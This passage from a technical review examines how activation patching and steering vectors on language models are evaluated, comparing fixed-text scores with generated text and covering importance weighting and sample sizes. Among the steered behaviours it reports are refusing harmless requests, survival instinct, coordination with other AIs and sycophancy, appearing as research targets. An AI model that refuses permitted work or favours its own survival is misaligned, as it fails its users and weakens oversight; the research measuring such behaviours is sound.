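With steering on, the new rhyme was about equally likely after either line, so the steered words did little to make it more likely. The altered states at the end of the first line produced most of the effect. With steering off, the model usually returned to the original rhyme after the steered line. Hanna and Ameisen used only couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully, which inflates the figure of 100 per cent, so the fall to 60 per cent may not mean that the steered words suit the original rhyme less well.

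The 8B and 14B models came closer to planning. Their steered lines overlapped less with the originals and suited the new rhyme slightly better. The lower overlap alone would be weak evidence of planning, since even rounding errors can change the wording of greedily decoded text. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan the rhyme to some extent but show little sign of adapting the line to it.

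### A patch that makes the model write out its reasoning

A patch can also change the kind of text a model writes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran two models on each GSM8K problem with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number. They then patched the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last position of the second prompt, at the same layer, and let the model answer. They repeated this for every reasoning token at about half of the layers.

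| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the final-number prompt | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate per patch, lowest to highest layer | 18–33% | 24–35% |

The figures above 99 per cent count a problem as solved if any of its many patches worked. A control with random vectors suggests that this criterion is lenient. On 100 problems, Llama-3.1-8B had about 65,000 successful patches. Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the hidden states in these patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7 per cent still led to the correct answer. That is an average of about 135 successes per problem with vectors that contain no information about it. These successes may be concentrated in easy problems, but the 99.5 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing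 how many problems random vectors solve at least once.

A stricter count uses the same relative position and layer for every problem. The best such location was in the first quarter of the reasoning. With a patch there, the model solved 71 to 80 per cent of problems when it had enough room to write, so one patch at one step can have a very large effect.

Most of that effect seems to come from the text the model writes after the patch. When a patch made Llama-3.1-8B write out full reasoning, 62.5 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 10.8 per cent when the model wrote only a final answer, which is close to its rate without a patch. When the model had room for fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter of the reasoning solved the most problems, but only after a search over at least 50 locations.

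Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain enough information to solve the problem. Many patches may instead merely make the model ignore the instruction to give only a number. The model can still read the question, so it then solves the problem in writing. The patches always came from reasoning about the same question. Patching in hidden states from reasoning about a different question would help separate the two explanations.

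They also measured each patch's effect on the probability of the answer token that the unpatched model had chosen. If $p$ is that probability before the patch and $\tilde p$ the probability after it, the patch effect is

$$\mathrm{PE}=\frac{p-\tilde p}{\tilde p}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives a patch effect of 17. This fixed-prefix score was high for all kinds of token, though somewhat lower for numbers. Success rates in the generated answers varied more between kinds of token, with patches from verbs succeeding 41.8 per cent of the time and patches from numbers used in a calculation 13.2 per cent. The patch effect measures only the loss of the old answer, so it can be equally large whether the model goes on to solve the problem or writes nonsense.

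### Is a wrong answer harder to leave than a right one?

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) claims that one patch is usually enough to turn a correct answer into a false one, while the reverse is much harder. The experiment sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon".

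Akarlar recorded hidden states from correct and false runs on the same prompt and patched states from each run into the other just after the first generated token. Each layer had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. A state from a false run turned a correct run false in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, at layer 20. A state from a correct run turned a false run correct in at most 33.3 per cent, at layer 24. Akarlar interprets this asymmetry as evidence that false answers form an attractor, a region of states that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

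The correction and corruption rates both need to be compared with unpatched runs. Sampling the prompts again without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4 per cent of the time, which is a suitable baseline for correction. Akarlar compares corruption with the same figure, but it should be compared with how often unpatched runs give a false answer. The paper doesn't report that rate for the eight prompts, but it could be as high as 89.6 per cent, or lower if some runs were neither correct nor false. Across all 27 prompts, 55 per cent of the unpatched continuations were false and 32 per cent were correct, so the eight prompts produced correct answers less often than the full set.

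The results for individual layers allow a more direct test. Adding up all 28 layers gives 672 trials in each direction:

| Patch | False | Correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| State from a false run into a correct run | 68.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| State from a correct run into a false run | 67.3% | 15.9% | 16.8% |

Patching in either direction had almost the same outcome, with about two thirds of the patched runs ending in a false answer. This makes corruption look easy and correction look hard, even though on average it made no difference which state went into which run.

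The simplest explanation is that the model samples the rest of the text anew after the patch and gives a false answer about as often as it usually does on these prompts. Patching a state from one false run into another led to a correct answer in 12.5 per cent of trials, which fits this explanation. The patched state and the words already written may instead have had equal and opposite effects. Patches between two correct runs, which Akarlar did not report, would help to decide between these explanations.

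The peak rates add little support for the claim. If every layer had the average rate and all trials were independent, the chance of at least one of 28 layers reaching 87.5 per cent corruption would be slightly above one half, and the chance of at least one reaching 33.3 per cent correction would be about the same. Repeated tests of the patch at layer 20 also gave very different results, with corruption at 87.5 per cent in one series and 58.3 per cent in another, and correction at 20.8, 29.2 and 12.5 per cent in three series. Akarlar reports a p-value of 0.025 for correction against the unpatched baseline, but the test uses the best layer and doesn't adjust for the search across layers. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, at layers chosen in advance.

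The repeated sampling still shows that the same prompt can lead to correct and false answers, and the Myanmar example shows that the first word can determine which. The first word doesn't determine this for every prompt. After "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," the printed correct and false continuations both begin with "it". The difference in next-token predictions after the first token is also weak evidence of an early commitment, because two groups of correct runs would differ there too if their first words differed.

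### Patching several steps

Akarlar also patched layer 20 at one to four consecutive steps. Correction rose from 3 of 24 trials (12.5 per cent) with one step to 8 (33.3 per cent) with four. The paper takes this as evidence that leaving a false answer requires sustained intervention, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 17 per cent of the time. Corruption rose by a similar amount, from 14 to 18 trials. Four steps at layer 20 did no better than the best single step at layer 24.

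Even a reliable gain would have more than one explanation. Each hidden state reflects the words in the run it comes from, so patching four steps gives the model information about four tokens of a correct answer. Pasting those four tokens into the text, without patching any activations, might work just as well. Comparing the two would show whether the four-step patch adds anything beyond the words.

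## Do scores on fixed text pick the steering interventions that work in generated text?

To steer a model, a researcher has to choose a direction, the layer or attention heads to apply it to, and a strength. Trying 32 layers at nine strengths gives 288 combinations per direction, and judging generated text for all of them takes a lot of time and compute. So researchers often score the combinations on fixed text and generate text only with the one that scores best. This works if the score ranks the combinations in roughly the same order as judging generated text would, even if it gets the size of each effect wrong.

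The usual fixed score comes from multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists two answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and the researcher compares the model's probabilities for the letters "A" and "B". To test the steering vector in generated text, she removes the options, lets the model write and has a judge grade the result. This changes both the task and the decoding, so either could cause a disagreement between the two scores.

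Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example in which only the task changes. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from people, and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the steered model wrote that it authorised the change. Without the options, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The model sampled both answers freely, so teacher forcing can't explain the difference. The two answers could differ by chance, but the example shows why a gap between a multiple-choice score and open-ended text may come from the change in task rather than from the difference between fixed and generated text.

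### Four ways to find a direction

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four methods of finding a steering vector, using seven behaviours and layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. All four start from activations $h_+$ on answers that show the behaviour and $h_-$ on answers that don't. One method takes the mean difference between them, and another trains a classifier to tell them apart and uses its weights. The other two use principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, either among the differences or among the activations themselves. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the vector $v$ that minimises

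$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+-h_--v\|^2$$

This result concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the text.

In multiple choice, the mean difference had the strongest effect on all seven behaviours, whether Im and Li added the vector or subtracted it. In generated text, which GPT-4 graded for the behaviour, it led on four and came second to the classifier on the other three. The table gives the gap between adding and subtracting the vector:

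| Behaviour | Multiple choice, mean difference (points) | Multiple choice, classifier (points) | Generated text, mean difference (grade) | Generated text, classifier (grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 20 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 61 | 42 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem) | 33 | 17 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 64 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
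| Self-awareness | 50 | 23 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 9 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 20 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The methods based on principal components were not the best for any behaviour in either setting. Multiple-choice scores therefore worked reasonably well for choosing which method to try first, but they predicted the size of the effect poorly. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the mean difference moved the multiple-choice score twice as far as the classifier did, but it moved the grades of generated text less (1.09, against 1.65 for the classifier), mainly because of the results for corrigibility.

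Which behaviours seem easy to steer also depends on the score. With the mean difference, refusal had the largest effect in multiple choice and almost the smallest in generated text, while one-boxing had the smallest effect in multiple choice and the largest in generated text. The rank correlation between the two scores over all seven behaviours is about −0.5, but with so few cases that could be chance.

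Refusal also shows how the gap between the scores for adding and subtracting a vector can mislead. With the mean difference, the generated answers scored 10 when Im and Li added the vector and 9.6 when they subtracted it. With the vectors from principal components, which hardly affected refusal in multiple choice, the answers scored about 4.5 either way. If the unsteered score, which Im and Li don't report, is close to 4.5, the mean difference made the model refuse far more whether it was added or subtracted.

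Im and Li compared the same methods on multiple choice and generated text, but with different vectors. For generated text, they learned new vectors from open-ended answers and used a single strength, whereas they had tuned the strength for multiple choice. The classifier's vector was also much shorter than the mean difference in the case they plotted, so some of the disagreement may come from strength rather than direction.

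### Choosing attention heads by whole responses

A fixed-text score need not rely on answer letters. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score attention heads by the probability of whole responses and then steer the best heads in free generation. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, works as follows:

1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as the same question with an instruction to answer in prose or in verse.
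2. Let the model answer both prompts by greedy decoding. This gives an original response $r_o$ (prose) and a contrasting response $r_c$ (verse), and a judge model checks that they differ as intended.
3. Run the model on the original prompt $x_o$, but replace the output $z$ of one attention head with its output $z_c$ from the contrasting prompt.
4. With this patch in place, compute the log-probabilities of both responses and subtract:

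$$\text{IE}=\log p(r_c\mid x_o,\,z\leftarrow z_c)-\log p(r_o\mid x_o,\,z\leftarrow z_c)$$

5. Repeat for every head and every pair of prompts, rank the heads by this score, and keep the top $k$ per cent for steering.

Without a patch, the difference between the two log-probabilities is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change how the heads rank. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of a response about 128 tokens long, with the earlier tokens supplied, so the score is teacher-forced. But it can detect a behaviour that no single token identifies, such as writing in verse.

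Patching one head at a time is slow, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which estimates every head's effect from the gradient using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. In a third version, they set each head's output to zero instead of patching it.

They tested the rankings on three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were to make the model refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku the user says they love, and answer in verse. For each ranking, they tried 12 values of $k$, 10 steering strengths and three steering methods. A generated response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top mark for each of behaviour, relevance and fluency.

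| How they ranked the heads | Average success in generated text |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear probes at the final token | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Setting heads to zero | 26% |

The averages are low because they include settings that are too weak or too strong. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5 per cent of the heads succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR-10.7B.

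This is good evidence that a score on fixed responses can find useful places to steer. The ranking in the last row used the same responses but did no better than chance, so scoring whole responses isn't enough. Setting a head to zero tests whether the model needs that head to distinguish the two responses. Steering requires heads that can introduce the behaviour, which patching in the activation from the contrasting prompt tests more directly.

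The benefit also depended on the steering method. When the method added the average difference between a head's outputs on the two kinds of prompt, at least one of the three rankings beat the probes or the random choice in 17 of 18 comparisons. With a trained intervention, this happened in only 8 of 18, so training can evidently make up for a poor choice of heads.

The ranking comes from patching one head at a time, while steering changes many heads at once, and their effects may interact. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also did not compare their ranking with one based on a single token. The advantage of scoring whole responses is therefore plausible but untested, and they leave this question to future work.

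The main test also reused the 50 prompt pairs used for the ranking. On new datasets, success rates were 40 to 80 per cent for refusal and 20 to 80 per cent for verse, but only 10 to 30 per cent for criticism. The haiku prompts were an easy test, since steering a random 3 per cent of the heads could succeed every time. In some models and tasks, steering all heads without extra scaling worked about as well as steering the chosen ones, though it sometimes made the text less fluent or relevant.

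### Settings chosen by multiple choice

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a multiple-choice score to choose settings and then tested exactly those settings in generated text. The study covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and steers with mean differences. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the answers with and without the behaviour, the score is the average over questions of

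$$\pi=\frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+}+e^{z^-}}$$

For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where the vector moved this score furthest in both directions. He then chose the strength with the largest gain among those that, by a cautious estimate, lowered accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. He did not change the settings after that.

The score was a very reliable measure of multiple-choice behaviour. The settings he selected at this and two other cost limits produced an average gain of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

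For generated text, Raj used 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, with greedy decoding. Another model graded how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. The last two columns split the results into the part that reverses with the sign of the vector and the part that both signs share:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Reverses with sign | Same for both signs |
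|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

Sycophancy changed as the multiple-choice score predicted. For refusal, subtracting the vector had the predicted effect, but adding it did not raise the grade above the unsteered level. Adding and subtracting the vector both slightly increased hallucination.

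The shared part is similar in size for all three behaviours. A general disturbance that, whatever the direction, makes the model less accurate and less consistent could produce this pattern. The split is only approximate, because Raj chose the strengths for the two signs separately. The changes are also small, and he did not check the judge's grades against human grades.

New questions alone don't explain why the hallucination vectors failed in the open-ended test. Raj applied the same vectors to new questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in a two-choice format, and the score moved in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The open-ended test changed both the task and the decoding, so we can't tell which change caused the failure.

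Raj grouped the responses into 288 triplets, each containing answers to one prompt with the vector subtracted, without steering and with the vector added. Before grading, he excluded 12 triplets in which one response was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. Seven of its 24 responses failed to end when he subtracted the refusal vector, as did five of 24 when he added the hallucination vector. The grades in the table leave out these cases, although a model that fails to finish 29 per cent of its answers would be hard to use.

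The limit on lost capability did not carry over well to generated text either. At the same settings, accuracy on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, fell by 10 percentage points on average. Generation may not fully explain the drop, because arithmetic is a different skill from those in the three protected tests and Raj used only 64 problems.

Raj generated text only with the settings selected by score, so his results show how well those settings worked, but not whether another layer or strength would have worked better. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied the strength in generated text and found that as they increased it, success rose, levelled off and then fell.

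### Likelihoods of open-ended answers

Pres and colleagues propose a score between multiple choice and free generation, which measures the probability the model gives to prewritten continuations of an open-ended prompt. They argue that an evaluation should use contexts like those in which people will use the model, account for the model's confidence, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

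Each prompt has a matching continuation, which shows the behaviour, and an opposing one, which shows its opposite. The researcher computes the log-likelihood of both under the original and the steered model. To make the two models comparable, she normalises each model's values by the average of the log-likelihoods of its likeliest opposing continuation and its least likely matching one. She then reports separately how far steering raises the values for matching continuations and lowers those for opposing ones. The score uses only the cases where the original model showed the weakest preference for the behaviour, for example the bottom quarter, so that answers it already strongly preferred don't dominate the average.

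Reporting the changes in likelihood separately for matching and opposing continuations can expose a vector that merely makes all the text less likely. On the weakest quarter of cases, a vector for myopia (preferring short-term rewards) lowered the likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.05 on the normalised scale, but it also lowered the likelihood of the matching ones by 0.02. An intervention for truthfulness raised the likelihood of the truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of the false ones by the same amount. Reporting only the difference between the two likelihoods would show a gain in both cases.

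Probabilities can also reveal an effect that one generated answer hides. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model continued "I would prefer the" with "latter", which meant waiting. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" added another 0.16 on the myopic side. With a different random seed, the model would often have started a myopic answer. Generating many answers would reveal this too, but would take more compute.

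Pres and colleagues use open-ended prompts, but they concede that the text they score is still off-policy. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so they may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write. Pres and colleagues consider this less serious because they compare likelihoods before and after steering. They also concede that the score ignores most of the next-token distribution and can miss cases where only the top token shows the behaviour.

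The score of a single long answer also may not reflect how often the behaviour appears in generated text. Suppose steering raises the answer's log-probability from −100 to −90. The answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely, but the model will still almost never write it, so how often the behaviour appears depends on all the other answers that show it. Generative Causal Mediation avoids using another model's text but has the same problem, because it scores only one response of each kind per prompt. Pres and colleagues did not test whether vectors with better likelihood scores produce the behaviour more often in generated text, so their results support the design of the score more than its accuracy.

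### Predicting which concepts are steerable

A researcher could save more work by predicting whether steering will succeed before trying it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's. Each layer's score is the share of prompts on which the correct next token ranks first.

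Billa tested this on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers. The highest score over all layers predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. But Billa measured success by the change in the probability of one next token on a fixed prompt, so the correlations are between two fixed-prefix scores and don't test steering in generated text.

This is partly because both scores use the same output matrix $W$. If later layers and rescaling have little effect, adding a vector $d$ to the hidden state changes the logits by about $Wd$. When multiplying by $W$ already separates the model's activations for two answers, adding the difference between those activations is likely to raise the right answer's logit.

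The high correlations also depended on comparing sets of prompts with the same structure. For concepts that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. In a small demonstration, Billa steered prompts whose answer was London towards "Paris". Steering at the layer selected using the score changed the completions of two small models, while steering at the middle layer had no effect. This result is encouraging but covers only one pair of cities.

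The best layer may depend on the kind of behaviour. For facts, late layers did best on Billa's score, such as layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, whereas the layers that did best on Raj's multiple-choice score were mostly between a third and a half of the way through the network. Neither study ranked the layers by their effect on generated text.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also predicts steering success from activations and tests the predictions on 36 sets of binary-choice questions. Steering vectors worked more reliably when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions.

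### Why direction carries over more easily than size

A multiple-choice score measures the local shift at one position. By the telescoping identity in the second section, the change in behaviour is a sum of such shifts over the whole text, each weighted by how much the choice of token affects the behaviour. The direction of the shift carries over to generated text if, at the positions that matter, the vector mostly favours tokens that lead to the behaviour. Predicting the size of the change in behaviour requires much more information.

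One reason is that, as the first section showed, a shift in logits barely changes a probability near zero. If the starting probability is 50 per cent, a gain of 12 percentage points, about the average in Raj's study, is a shift of 0.49 nats in log-odds. The same shift raises a probability of 1 per cent only to 1.6 per cent. A model may give two listed answers equal probability but almost never produce the behaviour when it writes freely.

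The multiple-choice average can also combine opposite effects. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, Im and Li found that steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 points, depending on the behaviour. The overall gain came from the other questions. If the unsteered model already favoured the target behaviour on a larger share of a set of open-ended prompts, steering could show a smaller or even reversed effect there.

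In generated text, the steering vector usually acts again at every new token. Suppose a response has ten points at which the model might start to refuse, each with a probability of 10 per cent. A shift of 0.49 nats raises each probability to about 15 per cent, and the chance of at least one refusal from 65 to 81 per cent. The generated text can also counteract the vector, for example when a steered model goes off topic, then corrects itself by starting again.

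Steering can damage coherence without lowering $\pi$, because $\pi$ compares only the probabilities of two tokens. If steering changes these from 60 and 30 per cent to 0.8 and 0.2 per cent, $\pi$ rises from 0.67 to 0.80. The score has improved, but the model now produces some other token 99 per cent of the time. Adding up the two probabilities would reveal this without running the model again, but not damage that appears only after several sentences.

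Stopping depends on the end-of-text token, which is never scored in multiple choice. Under greedy decoding, a modest shift that keeps this token in second place is enough to make the response continue, often in a loop. As with edited models, adding a stop token to the fixed text would test whether the model stops there, but not whether a steered response would ever reach a similar stopping point.

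## How can an experiment separate the direct effect from the effect through the text?

A steered model may refuse late in a reply either because the steering is still acting or because of what it wrote earlier. Ordinary rollouts can't separate these explanations, because the same version of the model writes the whole text. An experiment can separate them by having one version write the opening and another finish the reply.

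### Two writers, two finishers

The researcher chooses a cut, for example after 50 tokens, and collects openings from the original and the intervened model on the same prompts. Each version then continues both kinds of opening. The table gives invented refusal rates for the four combinations:

| | Opening by the original model | Opening by the intervened model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished by the original model | 10% | 22% |
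| Finished by the intervened model | 15% | 40% |

The total effect is 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40 per cent. It has three parts:

- The direct effect on the original model's openings is 15 − 10 = 5 points.
- The text-mediated effect, with the original model finishing both kinds of opening, is 22 − 10 = 12 points.
- The interaction is (40 − 22) − (15 − 10) = 13 points.

The interaction is the largest part, so a single figure for the direct effect would be misleading. The intervention adds 5 points when the original model wrote the opening but 18 when the intervened model did. Both figures are differences between values of $M(a,b)$, as in the second section, except that $a$ now writes the whole remainder instead of one token.

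The direct effect here therefore includes any effect that passes through words written after the cut. The whole effect counts as direct if the cut comes before the first token, and as text-mediated if it comes after the last. Repeating the experiment at several cuts shows where in the text the words begin to carry the effect. To exclude later words, the researcher can read the next-token probabilities at the cut instead of letting the model continue.

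In medicine, researchers cannot give a patient a drug while holding blood pressure at the level that the same patient would have had without it, so estimates of direct effects rest on assumptions about unobserved causes. With a language model, researchers can run such mixed combinations, for example by applying an intervention while feeding the model text generated without it. The prefilling and transplant experiments in the fifth section each included some of these combinations.

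### What must change at the cut

To move an opening from one version of the model to another, the researcher should transfer only its tokens. If the researcher just switches the steering off after 50 tokens, the steered keys and values stay in the cache, and a cell labelled "finished by the original model" includes part of the direct effect. The original model must process the opening again from the start, without the intervention. For the row finished by the intervened model, that model also reprocesses the opening, with the intervention applied wherever it would have acted during generation.

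*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, a 2025 paper on steering tense and aspect, evaluates steered text by feeding it back to the model without any intervention and applying trained classifiers to the new activations. Classifiers applied during steering might have detected the added vector itself, regardless of what the model wrote.

A third row can separate the effect of the cache from the effect of continued steering. The model reads the opening with the intervention on, then the researcher switches the intervention off at the cut but keeps the cache. This row differs from the original model's row by the effect of the altered cache, and from the intervened model's row by the effect of steering the later tokens.

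For a one-off intervention, two rows are enough, because the intervention isn't applied to the later tokens. The design therefore suits the question that Zhu and Zhu leave open, whether altered states or generated words sustain the effect of steering one token. This question arises most clearly in their tests on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Steering only the first one or five positions, starting at the last prompt token, influenced whether the model, after writing out its reasoning, put its final answer in a box or in plain text.

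The steering could plausibly have affected the format through the cache. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, adding a vector to an existing token can give an attention head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given. The altered cache entry could therefore act like an additional instruction, though the proof covers only a single head and holds the other states fixed. The model may also have written something early that settled the format. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by cutting the text just before the final answer and having the model reread it and answer without steering. If the format stayed the same, the text alone would be enough to produce it.

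The openings also have to be representative of what each model writes. Choosing only openings that already sound like refusals would inflate the text-mediated effect, and with hand-written openings the experiment would measure the effect of text that the models may never produce. Replies that end before the cut should stay in the results with the outcome they already have, since dropping them would select for long replies.

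Rereading an opening in one pass can also change the rounding, so all four cells should go through the same procedure, including the one in which the original model continues its own opening. As a related control, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) runs the steering code with the strength set to zero, which shows any drift between that setup and the one that produced the original responses.

### Reweighting the original model's rollouts

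Sometimes the researcher already has many rollouts of the original model and would like to avoid generating more. Importance weighting, the exact correction mentioned in the second section, estimates the intervened model's outcome rate from them by multiplying each outcome by the ratio $q/p$ for its text:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]=\sum_y q(y)f(y)=\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_p[w\,f],\qquad w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}$$

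Computing $w$ takes a teacher-forced pass of each model along the rollout, so fixed-text scores can in principle give an exact free-running rate. The second section's refusal example shows the calculation:

| Reply | Probability under $p$ | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry but" (refuses) | 5% | 5.4 | 27% |
| "Sorry for" (helps) | 5% | 0.6 | 3% |
| "Sure" (helps) | 90% | 0.78 | 70% |

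The weighted refusal rate is 27 per cent, which is the intervened model's true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy because it depends on the few refusals in the sample, each of which counts 5.4 times. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the variance for $n$ rollouts as

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[f^2 w]-\big(\mathbb{E}_q[f]\big)^2\Big)$$

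Here the variance of the reweighted estimate is $(0.27\times5.4-0.27^2)/n$, or $1.39/n$. Sampling from the intervened model gives a variance of $0.27\times0.73/n$, or $0.20/n$, so it takes about seven reweighted rollouts to match the precision of one new rollout.

### Why the weights fail on long texts

Suppose the original model is equally likely to choose either of two words at every position, and the intervention raises the chance of one of them to 60 per cent. A text's weight is multiplied by 1.2 each time the favoured word appears and by 0.8 each time the other appears. In texts sampled from the original model, these factors average 1, and so does their product over the whole text.

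A typical text from the original model contains the two words about equally often, and each pair multiplies the text's weight by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 500 tokens the weight is $0.96^{250}$, or about 0.00004. The average weight is still 1 only because a few texts have enormous weights. The intervened model typically writes the favoured word 300 times in 500 tokens, which gives a weight of about 24,000. The original model writes it 300 or more times in only about one in 200,000 rollouts. A sample of a few thousand rollouts will almost certainly contain no such text, so the estimate will be far too low.

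Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the number of samples needed is roughly $\exp\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big)$. The divergence grows in proportion to length in this example, so the sample size grows exponentially:

| Tokens | Weight of a typical original text | Rollouts needed, from KL | Rollouts needed, from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 7 | 51 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 24,000 | 330 million |
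| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 560 million | about $10^{17}$ |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the result holds only up to a factor that depends on how widely the log-weights vary. At 500 tokens, one standard deviation of the log-weight corresponds to a factor of about 85. Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that calculating the sample size from the variance can give a far larger number than necessary, as in the last column. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so rare, large weights have less influence on it.

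A failed estimate may look stable, because when the sample contains none of the heavily weighted texts, the remaining weights are all small and so is the calculated error. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by this empirical variance. The average weight is a better warning sign. It should be close to 1 but probably falls well short if the sample is too small. Some researchers divide the estimate by the sum of the weights, which makes the average exactly 1 and removes the warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that this version needs about as many samples as the original.

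*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions monitoring the effective sample size, usually calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. A low value means that a few rollouts dominate the estimate, but a high value can't rule out that the sample is missing heavily weighted texts. The paper also suggests reducing the divergence instead of collecting more samples. A researcher studying steering could do this by generating rollouts at a few strengths and reweighting them only to nearby strengths.

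Weighting only a short opening also limits the spread. The original model writes the opening and the intervened model continues it. Weighting each result by $q/p$ along the opening then gives the rate for the intervened model's own openings. The text after the opening needs no weight, however long it is. In the refusal example, if the opening is just the first word, "Sorry" has a weight of 3, and $0.1\times3\times0.9$ gives the correct 27 per cent.

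Weighting only the current token corrects for less. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model on interactions in which a larger "teacher" sometimes takes over a turn. They weight each teacher token by the ratio of the small model's probability to the teacher's, which recovers the intended KL divergence at that prefix. Without this weighting, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, fell from 27.5 to 21.5. But they point out that the weighting doesn't correct for which prefixes the teacher's turns produced. A researcher who reweights single tokens this way still measures a local effect on text the model didn't write.

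### How many rollouts it takes

The direct effect in the first table is a rise from 10 to 15 per cent. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size), a standard approximation gives the number of independent rollouts per arm:

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)}{(r_2-r_1)^2}$$

With $r_1=0.10$ and $r_2=0.15$, this is about 680. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculation of this kind. The cost rises steeply as effects get smaller or rarer:

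| Change in outcome rate | Rollouts per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

By the same formula, a patching experiment with 24 trials per condition, such as Akarlar's, could reliably detect a rise from 12.5 per cent only if the new rate were nearly 50 per cent.

Detecting an interaction takes more rollouts because its estimate combines the sampling noise of four cells. With the invented refusal rates, detecting the 13-point interaction would take 290 rollouts per cell, while detecting a 5-point interaction would take nearly 2,000.

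These figures assume independent rollouts. Ten rollouts from one prompt share whatever makes that prompt likely to produce a refusal, so they carry less information than ten from different prompts. *evalci* credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with measuring this problem, in which treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. If both arms use the same $K$ prompts, with $m$ rollouts per prompt in each arm, the variance of the estimated effect is

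$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\mathrm{Var}(d)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_1(1-r_1)]+\mathbb{E}[r_2(1-r_2)]}{m}\right)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rates for a single prompt, and $d$ is their difference. More rollouts per prompt reduce only the second term, and shrinking the first term requires more prompts.

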